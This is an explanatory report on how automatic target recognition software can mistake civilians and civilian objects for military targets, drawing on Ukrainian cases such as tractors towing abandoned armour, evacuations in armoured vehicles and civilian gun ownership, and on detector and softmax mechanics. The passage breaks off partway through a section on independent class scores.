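# Civilian activity and civilian objects that automatic target recognition can mistake for military targets

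## The problem and the terms it needs

Automatic target recognition is software that finds and classifies possible military targets in data from cameras, radars and other sensors. Civilians in a war zone appear in the same data, and some of what they do looks military. A short video of such a scene started to circulate online on 27 February 2022, three days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. *Ukrainian Farmers in Tractors Are Driving Away With Russia's Armor* (Wiehe, 2022) describes a blue tractor dragging what looks to be an unmanned Russian armoured personnel carrier down an unpaved road. Such footage is hard to verify, and Snopes' *Did Ukrainian Farmer Steal Russian Soyuz Rocket?* shows that one popular tractor picture is a composite, but the scene is simple enough to serve as an example.

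A person watching the clip can easily see that a farmer is towing a vehicle its crew has apparently abandoned, and that nobody is fighting. Recognition software only gives each object in the frame a name from a list that its developers fixed beforehand. That list may well include "armoured personnel carrier", which would be correct, but it has no entry for a farmer towing away a carrier that an army abandoned. The scene therefore raises two questions: which name the software will give to something outside its list, and what a soldier or a weapon's software may infer from a correct name.

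### Automatic target recognition and the class library

According to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), automatic target recognition dates from the 1970s and had relied on pattern recognition ever since. Developers store a template for each type of target in a "target identification library", and the software compares the signature that a sensor picks up with those templates. The criteria are often simple, commonly shape and height for a tank, speed or radio emissions for a missile, and an acoustic signature for a submarine. The software cannot learn new signatures after deployment, and it ignores anything that matches no template. SIPRI acknowledges that this distinguishes military from civilian things, though only very crudely. For example, a personnel carrier under tow has the same shape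 and height as one with a crew, so those criteria cannot tell them apart.

Researchers have since turned to neural networks, which learn the distinguishing features from labelled example images. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) divides the job into detection, which proposes the regions of an image where a target may be, and classification, which assigns each region to a category. A detector, in the usual computer vision sense, does both. It draws a box around each object and gives the box a class and a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 that is not necessarily the probability that the class is right.

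In 2017 SIPRI still classed machine learning for target recognition as experimental research, because nobody could be sure how a trained network would react to input very different from its training data. In 2022 Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, reported in *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* that the range of target types open to such systems had grown. It counted neural networks among the advances behind target recognition.

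With either method, somebody fixes the list of possible answers, called the class library, before the system goes into use. This list can be short. The DSIAC images, on which Safaei and colleagues trained and tested their method, cover eight classes: a pickup, a sport vehicle, and six military vehicles of Soviet design (the BTR-70 personnel carrier, the BRDM-2 scout car, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the T-72 tank, the ZSU-23 anti-aircraft gun and the 2S3 self-propelled howitzer). Military data sets are often classified, as SIPRI notes, so a research list does not show which classes any particular weapon uses. Euronews' *Tug-of-war* (2022) shows an MT-LB, a 1970s armoured carrier, behind a tractor in the Kharkiv region. A photo caption in Briefly's *Tug-of-war* describes the scene as a re-enactment of the original tow. Neither vehicle is among the eight classes, so a recogniser limited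 to them could not name either one correctly.

Systems differ in how the name is used. In some, it is advice to an operator who decides whether to attack. In others, which mostly defend ships, vehicles and bases against incoming projectiles, the weapon can engage without anyone's direct involvement. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, lists the Phalanx gun, which protects ships, and the Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts for radars, among existing systems of this general kind. Neither searches for vehicles on farm roads. For cameras and ground scenes, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that watches over the law of war, reported in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) that armed forces used computer vision to sort images and video but did not let the software act on the result. There is interest in going further.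 In an undated research call, *Research Area 3*, the Doolittle Institute sought work on target recognition, including deep learning, for the seekers of guided weapons, the sensor heads that steer them to a target.

Misidentification is an attack on a civilian or a civilian object in the belief that it is a military target. A wrong label on a screen harms nobody by itself, but it can lead to such an attack. A correct label can too, and misidentification also happens without any software.

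### Closed-set and open-set recognition

The standard account of how recognition programs fail on objects outside their class list comes from general computer vision, not weapons research. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues pointed out that researchers almost always tested these programs on classes known from training, which they called closed-set recognition. A closed-set recogniser can output an entry from its class library, or nothing. In open-set recognition, classes absent from training turn up in use, so the program must be able to reject an object as "unknown" instead of always returning the most likely class.

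Scheirer and colleagues proposed a measure of how open a given problem is:

openness = 1 − √( 2 × training classes ÷ (testing classes + target classes) )

Training classes are those the recogniser learned, target classes are those it is supposed to identify, and testing classes are those that appear in front of it. If all eight classes in the library above are targets and the world contains only those eight kinds of object, the fraction is 16 ÷ 16 and the openness is zero. If a hundred kinds pass the sensor, the fraction is 16 ÷ 108 and the openness is about 0.62. With a thousand kinds, the openness is about 0.87. Openness describes the task and does not measure how well a particular recogniser performs it, but it shows that the problem grows with the variety of the surroundings even when the software stays the same.

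Their illustration shows why a program can give an unfamiliar object a familiar name, often with high confidence. The program learns to separate dogs from birds and frogs by drawing a boundary between the examples. It then labels anything on the dogs' side a dog, including a raccoon, however far it is from any dog in the training set. Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all known examples "open space", and define open space risk as the share of the positively labelled region that is open space. Safaei and colleagues explain that a closed-set classifier for military targets likewise assigns unknown objects to known classes with high confidence, because its training never included an unknown.

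Specialists regard two obvious remedies as insufficient. The first is to add a class called "other". Bendale (2016) accepts that this works for uninteresting things the developers thought of, but argues that nobody can supply examples of every unknown object. The second is to discard any result with a low score. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of the field, argues that "uncertain is not unknown", because an unfamiliar object does not always produce an uncertain result.

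If a closed-set recogniser outputs nothing for the tractor, the list of detections shows only the carrier. An "unknown" box beside the carrier would at least show an operator that the scene contains something else. But open-set recognition cannot prevent the mistake if the library has an entry for the carrier. Even a perfect open-set recogniser will then name the carrier correctly and not reject it, because the software identifies objects and does not assess whether the scene is civilian.

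### What makes a person a civilian and an object a military objective

Protection under the law of war depends on facts that a picture shows only in part. For objects, the rule is in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. ICRC's *Military objectives* explains that to count as a military objective, an object must "make an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it, wholly or partly, must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, an entry in a legal handbook of the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn, stresses that an object has to meet both criteria and that attackers must judge each case separately. Any object that fails the test is a civilian object.

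Appearance is decent evidence of an object's nature, meaning what its makers built it to be, and a picture can also show its location. Use is harder to judge because a single frame shows only one moment of it, and purpose, meaning intended future use, does not show at all. The second criterion, whether the loss of a particular carrier would give the attacker an advantage, depends on circumstances such as who has it now, whether it runs and where it is going. A farmer had the MT-LB near Kharkiv, although in theory, as Briefly's story notes, it still belonged to the Russian forces. The same vehicle can also gain or lose protected status over time. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Protected objects and property* gives the customary rule that civilian objects have protection "unless and for such time as they are military objectives". The guide adds that, in doubtful cases, parties must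 assume that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not serving a military one, a presumption that fits a tractor better than an armoured carrier.

Whether a person is a civilian depends on membership. ICRC's *Civilian person* defines a civilian in an international armed conflict as anyone who neither belongs to the armed forces nor takes part in a *levée en masse*, the spontaneous rising of inhabitants against an approaching invader. In a non-international conflict, civilians are all those who belong neither to the state's armed forces nor to an organised armed group. The presence or absence of a uniform is evidence of status but does not settle it, and in an international conflict anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Civilians can lose their protection through their conduct. Under Article 51(3), as reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art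 51*, they keep it "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Direct participation has a beginning and an end, and whether towing away an enemy's vehicle could ever qualify is a legal question that depends on the particular case.

Image recognition can establish little about ownership, membership or intent. The ICRC's 2019 paper describes a "semantic gap" between human and machine vision. An algorithm processes an object in an image as an array of numbers that represent pixels. It can learn that two things tend to occur together, such as a cat and a chair in the paper's example, without understanding what either is or why they are together. SIPRI found the same gap in the sentry guns of the time, whose software could establish that a target was human but not whether that person was a soldier. Better images would improve the labels without supplying these missing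 facts.

### Three ways in which a scene misleads

The farm scene shows a military object in civilian hands, meaning a real tank, army truck or weapon that a civilian is towing, riding in or carrying. The system can label the object correctly. The error comes later, when somebody infers from the object that the people with it are fighters, or that the vehicle is still in military use. More training images of carriers do not help and may hurt, because they make the system more confident in a label that was already correct.

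With lookalikes, the label itself is wrong. A lookalike is a civilian object whose image resembles that of a weapon or a military vehicle, such as a long farm tool on a man's shoulder, or a tractor to which its owner has bolted steel plates. If the class library has an entry for the rifle but none for the tool, the closest available label is "rifle". More classes, better sensors or a working "unknown" output could in principle reduce this kind of error, but they would not help in the case of the towed carrier.

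Ordinary behaviour can also look hostile even when no single object in the scene is suspicious. A detector may correctly identify a person and a pickup, but the pattern of activity can mislead, as when someone digs beside a road or several vehicles drive close together at night. An analyst watching a video feed, or software that sorts movements into categories, may interpret this as preparation for an attack. Both infer intention from positions and times, and innocent reasons for the same movements are seldom visible from the air.

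The three errors can occur together. Civilians who flee in an army truck are using a military object, and if several trucks follow one another, their movement also resembles that of a military column. Distinguishing the errors is still useful because a test of labelling accuracy measures only the error caused by lookalikes. A recogniser could score perfectly on such a test and still make the other two.

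### Why deliberate deception is a different problem

Armies also try to make recognition fail. They set out decoys, paint and cover their vehicles, and sometimes fighters dress as civilians. The resulting images may be hard to tell from the scenes above, but a deceiver wants the error, chooses the image to cause it, and changes the image when the trick stops working. The ICRC paper describes a well-known demonstration in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed a 3-D printed turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle. A farmer with a hoe is not trying to deceive anyone. He would want to be labelled correctly, and he does not know which classes the library contains.

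*Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, a Popular Science article about a study by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, makes a similar distinction between data that an enemy falsifies and data that are simply messier than anything in the laboratory. The study, *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), warns of failures that are inevitable but impossible to anticipate individually. Civilian improvisation fits that description, because people in a war are certain to use vehicles and tools in ways that no developer has photographed, but no one can list those ways in advance. The two kinds of data also call for different protective measures, since a search for tampering may expose a doctored image but can't flag an unaltered picture of a tractor and a carrier.

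Deception nevertheless puts civilians at greater risk. An operator who knows that the enemy uses decoys and plain clothes has a reason to distrust civilian appearance, even when the people in view really are civilians.

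## What civilians do in war that looks military

### Farmers who tow abandoned armour

Ukrainian farmers became famous in 2022 for towing away Russian armour, but for several weeks the evidence that they had done so was poor. Sources even disagree on the date of the first clip. Vice dated it to 28 February in an article of 16 March 2022. Farmers Weekly's *Ukrainian farmer uses tractor to ‘steal’ Russian tank* (2022) reproduces a post dated 27 February by a Ukrainian diplomat, Olexander Scherba, with what appears to be the same video.

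In the seven-second clip of the blue tractor, a man in civilian clothes runs after the towed vehicle. Neither Vice nor Farmers Weekly could say who he was. A subtitle quoted by Vice says the farmer stole the vehicle from under the noses of the Russians who had occupied it, but an anonymous source told Farmers Weekly that a lost soldier had got out and wandered off. The man may therefore be a soldier out of uniform, a neighbour or a passer-by, and the clip does not show which.

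More clips followed within days. In one, which reached Twitter on 28 February, a tractor appears to be towing a 9K33 Osa, a vehicle that launches surface-to-air missiles, while neighbours wave. A video from 2 March shows two John Deere tractors towing another missile vehicle. The Armourer's Bench's *Supercut* later compiled footage of tractors pulling army trucks, T-80 tanks and Grad rocket launchers. Tractors tow a different military vehicle from clip to clip, so a developer could not cover this activity by collecting pictures of one type of vehicle.

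Reporters also had trouble naming the vehicles. Farmers Weekly called the one in the first clip a tank, then added that it looked like an MT-LB carrier. Euronews later called the MT-LB near Kharkiv a tank too. Anyone who assembles training images from news captions will have some carriers labelled as tanks.

By mid-March Vice had counted about half a dozen clips. Bellingcat, an investigative group known for working out where and when footage was shot, told Vice that it had not geolocated or verified any of them. Other investigators seemed not to have done so either, and Vice said they were busy investigating cluster munitions and Russian troop movements. Snopes, in *Is This Tractor Towing a Russian Jet Captured in Ukraine?*, also could not confirm the videos, though it had found no grounds to call them fake.

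The fake pictures of farmers towing Russian weapons are better documented than the early videos. In *Facebook post uses edited images of Ukrainian farmers towing Russian weaponry*, Reyes (2022) traced four of the five pictures in a popular collage. Three were edited to add a tractor to existing photographs: a 2018 photograph of the Russian aircraft carrier Admiral Kuznetsov, one of a rocket in Kazakhstan, and one of a submarine in France. The fourth, of a jet behind a tractor, came from Croatia in 2011. Reyes could not authenticate the fifth, which shows a tank being towed. An automated search for pictures of tractors and captured weapons would collect all five.

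The best evidence comes from VOA's *Ukraine Celebrates Its Tank-Towing Farmers* (2022), a July report by Agence France-Presse in which two men gave their names. One of them, a tractor driver called Vitaliy Denysenko, found an MT-LB at Mala Rogan, some 30 kilometres from the Russian border, after the Russians withdrew at the end of March. He and his helpers waited until the military had cleared the field of mines, then pulled the vehicle out with two tractors and gave it to the army. His account doesn't involve a chase, and the army evidently knew the vehicle was there.

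Viktor Kychuk and his friends were in more danger when they took charge of a T-80 tank on 1 March in Slatyne, a town of 6,000 people 13 kilometres from Russia. Shells were falling at the time. He sent a regional official a clip of the group riding away on the tank, and the official put it on YouTube. Anyone who saw only that clip would have seen men aboard a tank close to the front.

These two accounts are much stronger evidence than an anonymous clip because they give names, places and dates. But both men were speaking at the launch of a postage stamp celebrating the tows, which may have encouraged them to embellish, and the pictures of Denysenko's MT-LB behind a tractor come from the re-enactment. It is reasonable to conclude that such tows happened several times, though the exact number is uncertain.

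Ukrainian officials encouraged such captures early in the war. The National Interest's *Captured Russian Tanks Not Subject to Taxes in Ukraine* quotes the country's anti-corruption agency, which told citizens who had captured a tank to "keep calm and continue to defend the Motherland". The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction traced the notice to an Interfax-Ukraine item of 1 March 2022. Headlines called it a tax exemption, but the agency was talking about asset declarations. It reasoned, apparently in earnest, that a captured tank was worth less than the threshold of 248,100 hryvnias, so its new owner did not have to report a significant change in property within ten days. The notice is genuine, but it does not prove that any particular tow took place.

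People had practical reasons for towing the vehicles. They stood in fields and villages, the army could use them, and Kychuk spoke of people cutting out wiring and carrying off equipment. The movement is misleading because a carrier on the road normally has fuel and a crew, and a tow cable is a thin line in an aerial image. Planners could have foreseen this in general terms, since a mechanised army that retreats across farmland leaves vehicles behind, and the strongest machine in most villages is a tractor. Tractors can also look organised when they aren't towing anything. Vice mentions a video of 15 March in which a convoy of them heads for the fields at Chulakivka, in the Kherson region, flying Ukrainian flags.

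### Flight in army trucks and armoured vans

When the Kakhovka dam on the Dnieper broke in June 2023, an Associated Press reporter saw civilians escape on army vehicles. *Citizens embark on chaotic scramble to escape floodwaters after Ukraine dam breach* (Chernov, 2023) describes dozens of people on an island at Kherson climbing onto the tops of military trucks or into rafts as shells passed overhead. National guard teams and emergency crews had come to fetch people who had tried to sit out the flood. One truck stalled in the rising water, and a man threw his German shepherd from its roof onto another truck. Ropes snapped during an attempt to tow two rafts behind a truck.

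This scene is far better documented than the first towing clips, because a named journalist watched it at a known place on a known day. The truck is the misleading cue, and the people packed on top make it look more military, since soldiers also ride on vehicles. A person looking at a clear picture would notice the dog, the rafts and the water. Less of that context would be visible from a greater height, or once the trucks had reached a dry road.

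Soldiers also crossed to the flooded villages that Russia occupied. In hromadske's *More than a hundred evacuees*, a battalion commander described how fighters of the Kherson Territorial Defence, part of Ukraine's armed forces, had brought civilians out. The Ukrainian military had first used a drone to drop water to one of the families, a mother and two children near Oleshky. The soldiers then travelled with the people they rescued, so it would have been wrong to classify the whole group as either civilians or fighters.

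Police in the Donetsk region now routinely evacuate civilians. A special unit of the National Police, the White Angels, brought more than 700 people out of the Kramatorsk district between September and November 2025, most of them elderly or unable to move on their own, according to Ukrinform's *White Angels evacuate over 700 people from Kramatorsk district in autumn*. The unit was still evacuating people in August 2026, when the region's official website published *The "White Angels" evacuated four more civilians from the burning city* (2026). In one evacuation described by the Ukrainian Red Cross, police drove a family of three adults and a five-year-old girl to Lyman in an armoured car, and volunteers then took them to the Poltava region.

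A reporter for DW's *'I didn't want to leave'* (2025) accompanied the unit to Sviatohorivka, a village near Dobropillia, in August 2025. The team travelled in an armoured vehicle with electronic combat equipment, presumably for use against drones. A charity volunteer drove and a police officer read the map. The passengers were a woman of 74 who walked with a cane and a woman of 70 who had lost her house to missiles a week earlier. From outside, the armour suggests that the vehicle is carrying troops. A receiver used to detect military transmissions could lead to the same mistake if it picked up signals from a jammer.

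Evacuation crews and refugees have tried to make their purpose visible. The February 2026 video image in ZMINA's *Another group of locals was evacuated from Druzhkivka, Donetsk Oblast* (2026) shows a dark green armoured police van with the word "EVACUATION" in large white Ukrainian letters along its side. DW's reporter met a couple who had tied a white ribbon to their car, hoping that Russian drones would not hit it. Such signs help only if whoever sees them can read them and wants to respect them, and lettering on the side of a van is hard to read from directly above.

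Gennady Yudin, who heads a White Angels crew, told Vchasno in *Mothers stay awake at night so their children won’t be 'taken apart* that the markings eventually made things worse. His crew peeled the White Angel stickers off its vehicles and removed their nets because Russian drones had begun hunting the vehicles as soon as they came into view. According to Vchasno, drones attacked a dozen armoured evacuation vehicles in 2025, even when the operators had watched civilians get in. The Public's *White Angel crew evacuated over 700 residents of Kramatorsk district in autumn* includes a June 2026 item about another hit, on an armoured vehicle that the humanitarian mission Proliska was using to evacuate civilians from Druzhkivka.

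These strikes are not good evidence of misidentification. If Yudin is right about what the operators saw, they attacked people they knew to be civilians, and better recognition would not have prevented the attacks. His account comes from one side and cannot establish what any individual operator believed. According to that account, though, deliberate attacks can also make recognition harder, because a crew may respond by removing the marks that distinguish its van from an army vehicle.

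In all these cases people are trying to get out alive, and an armoured vehicle or a high truck may be the only transport that can make the journey. Planners could easily have foreseen this, because armies own vehicles that can cross water and broken roads, and states also use them in peacetime disasters. A developer who treats every passenger in an army truck as a soldier overlooks the ordinary use of such trucks to evacuate civilians.

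### Civilians with guns

A gun is a weaker sign of military status in some countries than in others. The Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, published estimates of civilian gun holdings for most of the world in *Civilian Firearms Holdings, 2017*. The table gives the estimates for six countries where there has been war in the past decade.

| Country | Civilian firearms (estimate) | Per 100 people | Registered firearms |
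|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen | 14,859,000 | 52.8 | no figure |
| Ukraine | 4,396,000 | 9.9 | 800,000 |
| South Sudan | 1,255,000 | 9.6 | no figure |
| Syria | 1,547,000 | 8.2 | no figure |
| Sudan | 2,768,000 | 6.6 | 6,724 |
| Myanmar | 877,000 | 1.6 | no figure |

These numbers are rough and nearly ten years old. Five rest on expert estimates, and the Myanmar figure was estimated by analogy with other countries. They count guns, not owners, so the Yemeni figure does not mean that half of all Yemenis are armed. Even so, carrying a rifle is weaker evidence that someone is a fighter in Yemen than in Myanmar. Registration records don't help in Sudan, where the state had registered about one civilian gun in 400.

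Ukraine has much more recent data. Small Arms Survey's *Civilian firearm possession in Ukraine since the Russian invasion* (2025) reports that 6.9 per cent of households admitted to having a firearm in October 2025, compared with 6.0 per cent in June 2019. Because people may well conceal guns from pollsters, the paper also gives two higher estimates. Women disclosed guns less often than men, so the first estimate applies the men's answers to every household with an adult man, which gives 8.7 per cent. The second, 11.7 per cent, comes from asking people whether they knew for certain that their neighbours had a gun. The polls leave out occupied territory and refugees abroad, but within those limits they do not support the common belief that the war filled Ukrainian homes with guns.

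Other counts differ widely. The Public's *How many firearms are in circulation in Ukraine* gives an official figure of more than 1.16 million. EUAM Ukraine's *Five Million Illegal Firearms* (2025) describes a workshop at which Oleksandr Danutsa, a member of parliament, spoke of up to five million illicit firearms, more than triple the pre-war estimates. His comparison implies a pre-war estimate below 1.7 million, yet in 2017 the Small Arms Survey had put unregistered guns alone at about 3.6 million. "Illicit" and "unregistered" may not cover the same weapons, but the totals are still too inconsistent to be a good starting point for estimating how often a Ukrainian with a gun is a civilian.

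How people use their guns matters more. Schroeder, Fedirko and colleagues (2025), in *Weapons Compass*, report on a survey of 1,750 Ukrainians that ended in January 2025. In households without a current or former combatant, hunting was the main reason for having a gun, given by 42 per cent of owners. Only 3.5 per cent of all respondents carried a firearm for self-defence. The share was highest among men aged 30 to 59, at 9 per cent.

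Of the respondents who had fought or were still fighting, 24 per cent had carried a firearm for personal safety, compared with 4 per cent of those who lived with a combatant and 1 per cent of everyone else. Given the size of each group, that is roughly 29, 21 and 11 people, so about half of those who carried a gun for safety had been in combat, though the numbers are small. Some were still soldiers. Others were veterans who had gone home, and an armed veteran may keep a soldier's bearing and habits long after leaving the army.

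The invasion also put military rifles into civilian hands. Schroeder and colleagues cite press reports that the government distributed up to 25,000 automatic rifles at the outset, and 10,000 assault rifles in Kyiv alone. Some of the people who took them to defend their towns joined the fighting, so this group is a poor example of harmless gun-carrying. But civilians may also handle rifles in firearms classes. The cover photograph of *Weapons Compass* comes from a class for civilians in Zaporizhzhia in April 2022. Schroeder and colleagues also mention people who scavenged abandoned Russian arms, and others who found grenades in a hospital drawer, a café toilet and a heap of rubbish.

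People also carry long guns to defend themselves against drones. According to Vchasno, White Angels officers shoot down attacking drones with pump-action guns, which have saved almost every crew dozens of times. A still image of this shows a person in protective gear standing beside an armoured vehicle and aiming a weapon. The upward aim at a small aircraft indicates that the person is defending against a drone. Whether the officers count as civilians needs some care, because Ukraine's interior ministry told Schroeder and colleagues that police units take part in combat as well as evacuations. They may use the same uniforms, vehicles and guns for both.

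Developers could easily have anticipated hunters and other private gun owners, because gun ownership figures have been published for years. Before small attack drones became common, it was harder to predict that evacuation crews would fire shotguns at drones.

### Civilian machines that war has altered

Oleksandr Kryvtsov, a farmer near Hrakove in the Kharkiv region, had mines in his fields after the Russians left. *Ukrainian farmer comes up with novel way to demine his fields* (Hnidyi, Reuters, 2023) reports that he took protective panels from destroyed Russian vehicles, mounted them on his tractor and drove it over the ground by remote control to clear the mines so he could sow grain safely. Hnidyi photographed the machine at work on 26 April 2023.

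The tractor is hard to classify. It has the wheels and proportions of a farm vehicle, but it is partly covered in Russian armour that has kept its shape. It has no driver on board and moves slowly back and forth over a minefield, as a military mine-clearing vehicle would. The farmer is using it to prepare for the next harvest, which a picture of the tractor cannot show.

Soldiers modify farm machines too. Euromaidan Press' *Drones defending against drones anti UAV cages appear on Ukrainian Mavics* (2025) links to a video of a Ukrainian drone hitting what the outlet calls a Russian "combat-modified farm tractor" near Chasiv Yar. Armour on a tractor therefore doesn't show whether its user is a civilian or a soldier. The same is true of vans. Euromaidan Press' *These spiky Russian vans look like a joke* (2025) describes a bukhanka, a six-passenger van 4.4 metres long, that was a civilian vehicle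 until Russian troops covered it with spikes of steel reinforcing bar to keep drones off.

The threat that led soldiers to add those spikes also reaches civilians. First-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target through an onboard camera, can travel tens of kilometres when guided by fibre-optic cable, according to UNITED24 Media's *The last thing standing between civilians and Russian FPV drones*. The outlet also reports that at Izium, vehicles carrying building materials for a destroyed bridge have additional protection against drones. The nets that Yudin's crew removed from its evacuation vehicles served the same purpose. Such add-ons were originally a mark of front-line military vehicles.

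Most anti-drone netting hangs over roads, not on vehicles. In Izium, nets that tangle drone propellers cover the whole town, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). DW reports that residents of Orikhiv made their covering from donated fishing and construction nets and call it the "tunnel of life". From the air, netting along a road can easily look like camouflage over a military position, and it partly hides the vehicles beneath it. UNITED24 Media gives the main rule for these roads as "drive faster", so a civilian car there may also move like one trying to avoid attack.

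Civilians make these changes to protect themselves, and the changes mislead because the protection looks the same whoever uses it. It was foreseeable that civilians would copy a cheap cage or net that worked for soldiers facing the same drones. The exact forms were not foreseeable, because they depend on what the drones can do and what scrap is available.

### How much of this is unprecedented

Very little of this behaviour is new. People have always fled wars with whatever could carry them. In 2025 a police officer told DW about an elderly couple who had pushed a bedridden woman to the next village in a wheelbarrow. Improvised armour dates back at least to the Second World War, when Soviet crews sometimes welded bed frames to their tanks. The arming of Ukrainian civilians in 2022 also had a precedent. Schroeder and colleagues recount that makeshift defence efforts in 2014 let large quantities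 of weapons leak into civilian hands.

The tractor with a weapon in tow was not new either, and a picture of one was already publicly available. The collage that Reyes examined included a real MiG behind a real tractor. According to Snopes, the tractor was pulling the jet through Zagreb in 2011 to an exhibition for the twentieth anniversary of Croatia's armed forces. A Croatian news site had published the picture more than ten years before anyone passed it off as a Ukrainian capture.

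Some things seem new, at least on this scale, though each combines parts that already existed. They include whole towns covered with netting, police who keep a shotgun ready for drones while evacuating pensioners, and a remote-controlled farm tractor that clears mines and is fitted with armour from the army that laid them.

How well a recogniser handles an activity depends on whether its developers had suitable images and labelled them usefully, not on how old the activity is. The Zagreb photograph would not have helped a system whose training set did not include it, and a set from before 2022 could have left out towed armour even though towing is as old as the tractor. Since March 2022, developers have had plenty of towing footage, along with the composites and the carriers captioned as tanks. It is not publicly known whether any of this material has entered a military data set.

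New forms also spread quickly. When the first video of a spiked bukhanka appeared in June 2025, Euromaidan Press noted that Russian troops had started using metal quills only in the past month or so and had already tried them on an infantry fighting vehicle, a tank and an engineering vehicle. Images from the previous winter would therefore have been out of date by summer.

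## How a fixed class library labels a scene it has no class for

A drone might film a farmer on a tractor towing an abandoned tank along a road while a neighbour runs behind. Before anyone can use the footage to find a target, software proposes boxes around possible objects, scores each box against the class library, drops the boxes with low scores and links the rest from one frame to the next. In some weapons, it then ranks what is left as targets. Each step removes information about the scene, and later steps use only what remains.

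Armed forces and manufacturers seldom describe this chain in public. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the Swedish software company Scaleout, is one of the fuller accounts. It explains how a drone found and pursued vehicles at a snowy test site in Karlskoga, doing all its computing on board and with no operator intervening during the pursuit. Scaleout is describing its own product, so the article is more useful for learning how the parts fit together than for judging how well they work.

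### What the image and the boxes leave out

Distance can remove detail from an image before the detector processes it. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that target recognition in Ukraine once worked at 300 metres and now works at an average of 1 kilometre in combat. At 1 kilometre, each pixel from a hypothetical camera with a picture 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view would span about 60 centimetres of the scene. A seven-metre tank would be about 12 pixels long, the farmer's shoulders would fit into a single pixel, and a tow cable 3 centimetres thick would cover a twentieth of one. A zoom lens would capture more detail but less of the surroundings, so it might cut out the tractor. Either way, the detector may receive an image that lacks the best evidence that the tank is being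 towed.

Altitude has a similar effect. *Online Planning for Sparse Ground Target Search from a High-Altitude UAV* (2026) compares ways for a drone to search the ground with YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors. At higher altitudes, the baseline methods lost their advantage because they missed targets or reported the wrong ones.

The detector then has to find the places in the image that may contain an object. Its developers trained it to do this by drawing boxes around the listed objects in example images, and everything outside the boxes counted as background. If some of those images contained tractors that nobody boxed because "tractor" was not in the library, each one was an example of something to ignore. The detector may therefore propose no box for a tractor, even when it fills much of the picture.

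Detectors also tend to produce several boxes for one object, so the software deletes any box that overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring one. A tractor seen from the front partly hides the tank behind it, and their boxes may overlap so much that the software treats them as duplicates, particularly if it has given both the same class.

In Scaleout's system, the output for each surviving box consists of a class, the position of the box, a confidence score and a timestamp. It has no field for a relation between two boxes, so the detector cannot report that one vehicle is "towed by" another, that a vehicle is "driven by" a farmer, or that a person is "fleeing from" something. The network may well have used the pixels around the tank to compute its score, but it does not output a description of them. A programmer could add a rule that flags any two vehicles that stay the same distance apart. That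 rule would need a box for the tractor, though, and it would also flag two army trucks in a convoy.

### How softmax turns a poor match into a confident label

If the tractor does get a box, the classifier computes a raw score for each class in the library. A higher score means a better match. Many classifiers then convert the raw scores into probabilities with a formula known as softmax:

probability of a class = e^(raw score of that class) ÷ (sum of e^(raw score) over all classes)

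Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Raising it to the power of each score makes every result positive, and dividing each result by their sum makes them add up to 1. All of that 1 goes to the classes in the library, so none is left for anything else.

In an invented example, a system with five classes (truck, carrier, car, tank and person) receives a picture of the tractor. It gives "truck" a raw score of 3.1, and e^3.1 is about 22.2. The exponentials of all five scores add up to about 43.0, so the probability of "truck" is 22.2 ÷ 43.0, or 0.52. The table shows the other classes and the results after subtracting 3 from every raw score. The last two columns use a different formula, explained later.

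| Class | Raw score | Softmax | Raw score minus 3 | Softmax after subtraction | Independent score | Independent score after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 3.1 | 0.52 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Carrier | 2.4 | 0.26 | −0.6 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Car | 1.9 | 0.16 | −1.1 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Tank | 1.0 | 0.06 | −2.0 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Person | −1.0 | 0.01 | −4.0 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

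The system labels the tractor "truck". How alarming that is depends on what the developers meant by "truck". If their truck images all showed army trucks, the military classes are truck, carrier and tank, which together receive 84 per cent of the probability. If "truck" meant any lorry, only carrier and tank are military, and they receive 32 per cent. The label is the same in both cases, so an operator who sees only the word "truck" cannot tell which meaning applies.

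Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 3 from every score doesn't change the results. The subtraction divides both the numerator and the denominator of the formula by e^3, which cancels out. If "truck" leads "carrier" by 0.7, it is about twice as probable (e^0.7 is about 2.0), whether the two scores are 3.1 and 2.4 or 0.1 and −0.6. An object that matches every class badly can therefore get the same confident label as an object that matches one well, provided it matches one class less badly than the others. Some methods for labeling objects "unknown" use the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards.

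The result also depends on which classes the developers include. If they had left out "car" and the other scores stayed the same, the probability of "truck" would rise to 61 per cent and the military share from 84 to 99 per cent for the same picture. If they had instead added "tractor" and it scored 5.0, its probability would be 78 per cent and the military share would fall to 19. (In practice they would have to retrain the system, which would also shift the other scores.) A weapon designer who keeps the library short and purely military, perhaps to save computing power, therefore leaves the software with no civilian class for a tractor.

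None of these numbers comes from a real weapon. They show that softmax can produce a confident wrong label, but not how often it does.

### How the tractor can vanish instead

Other detectors score each class separately, with a formula that ignores the remaining classes:

independent score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−raw score))

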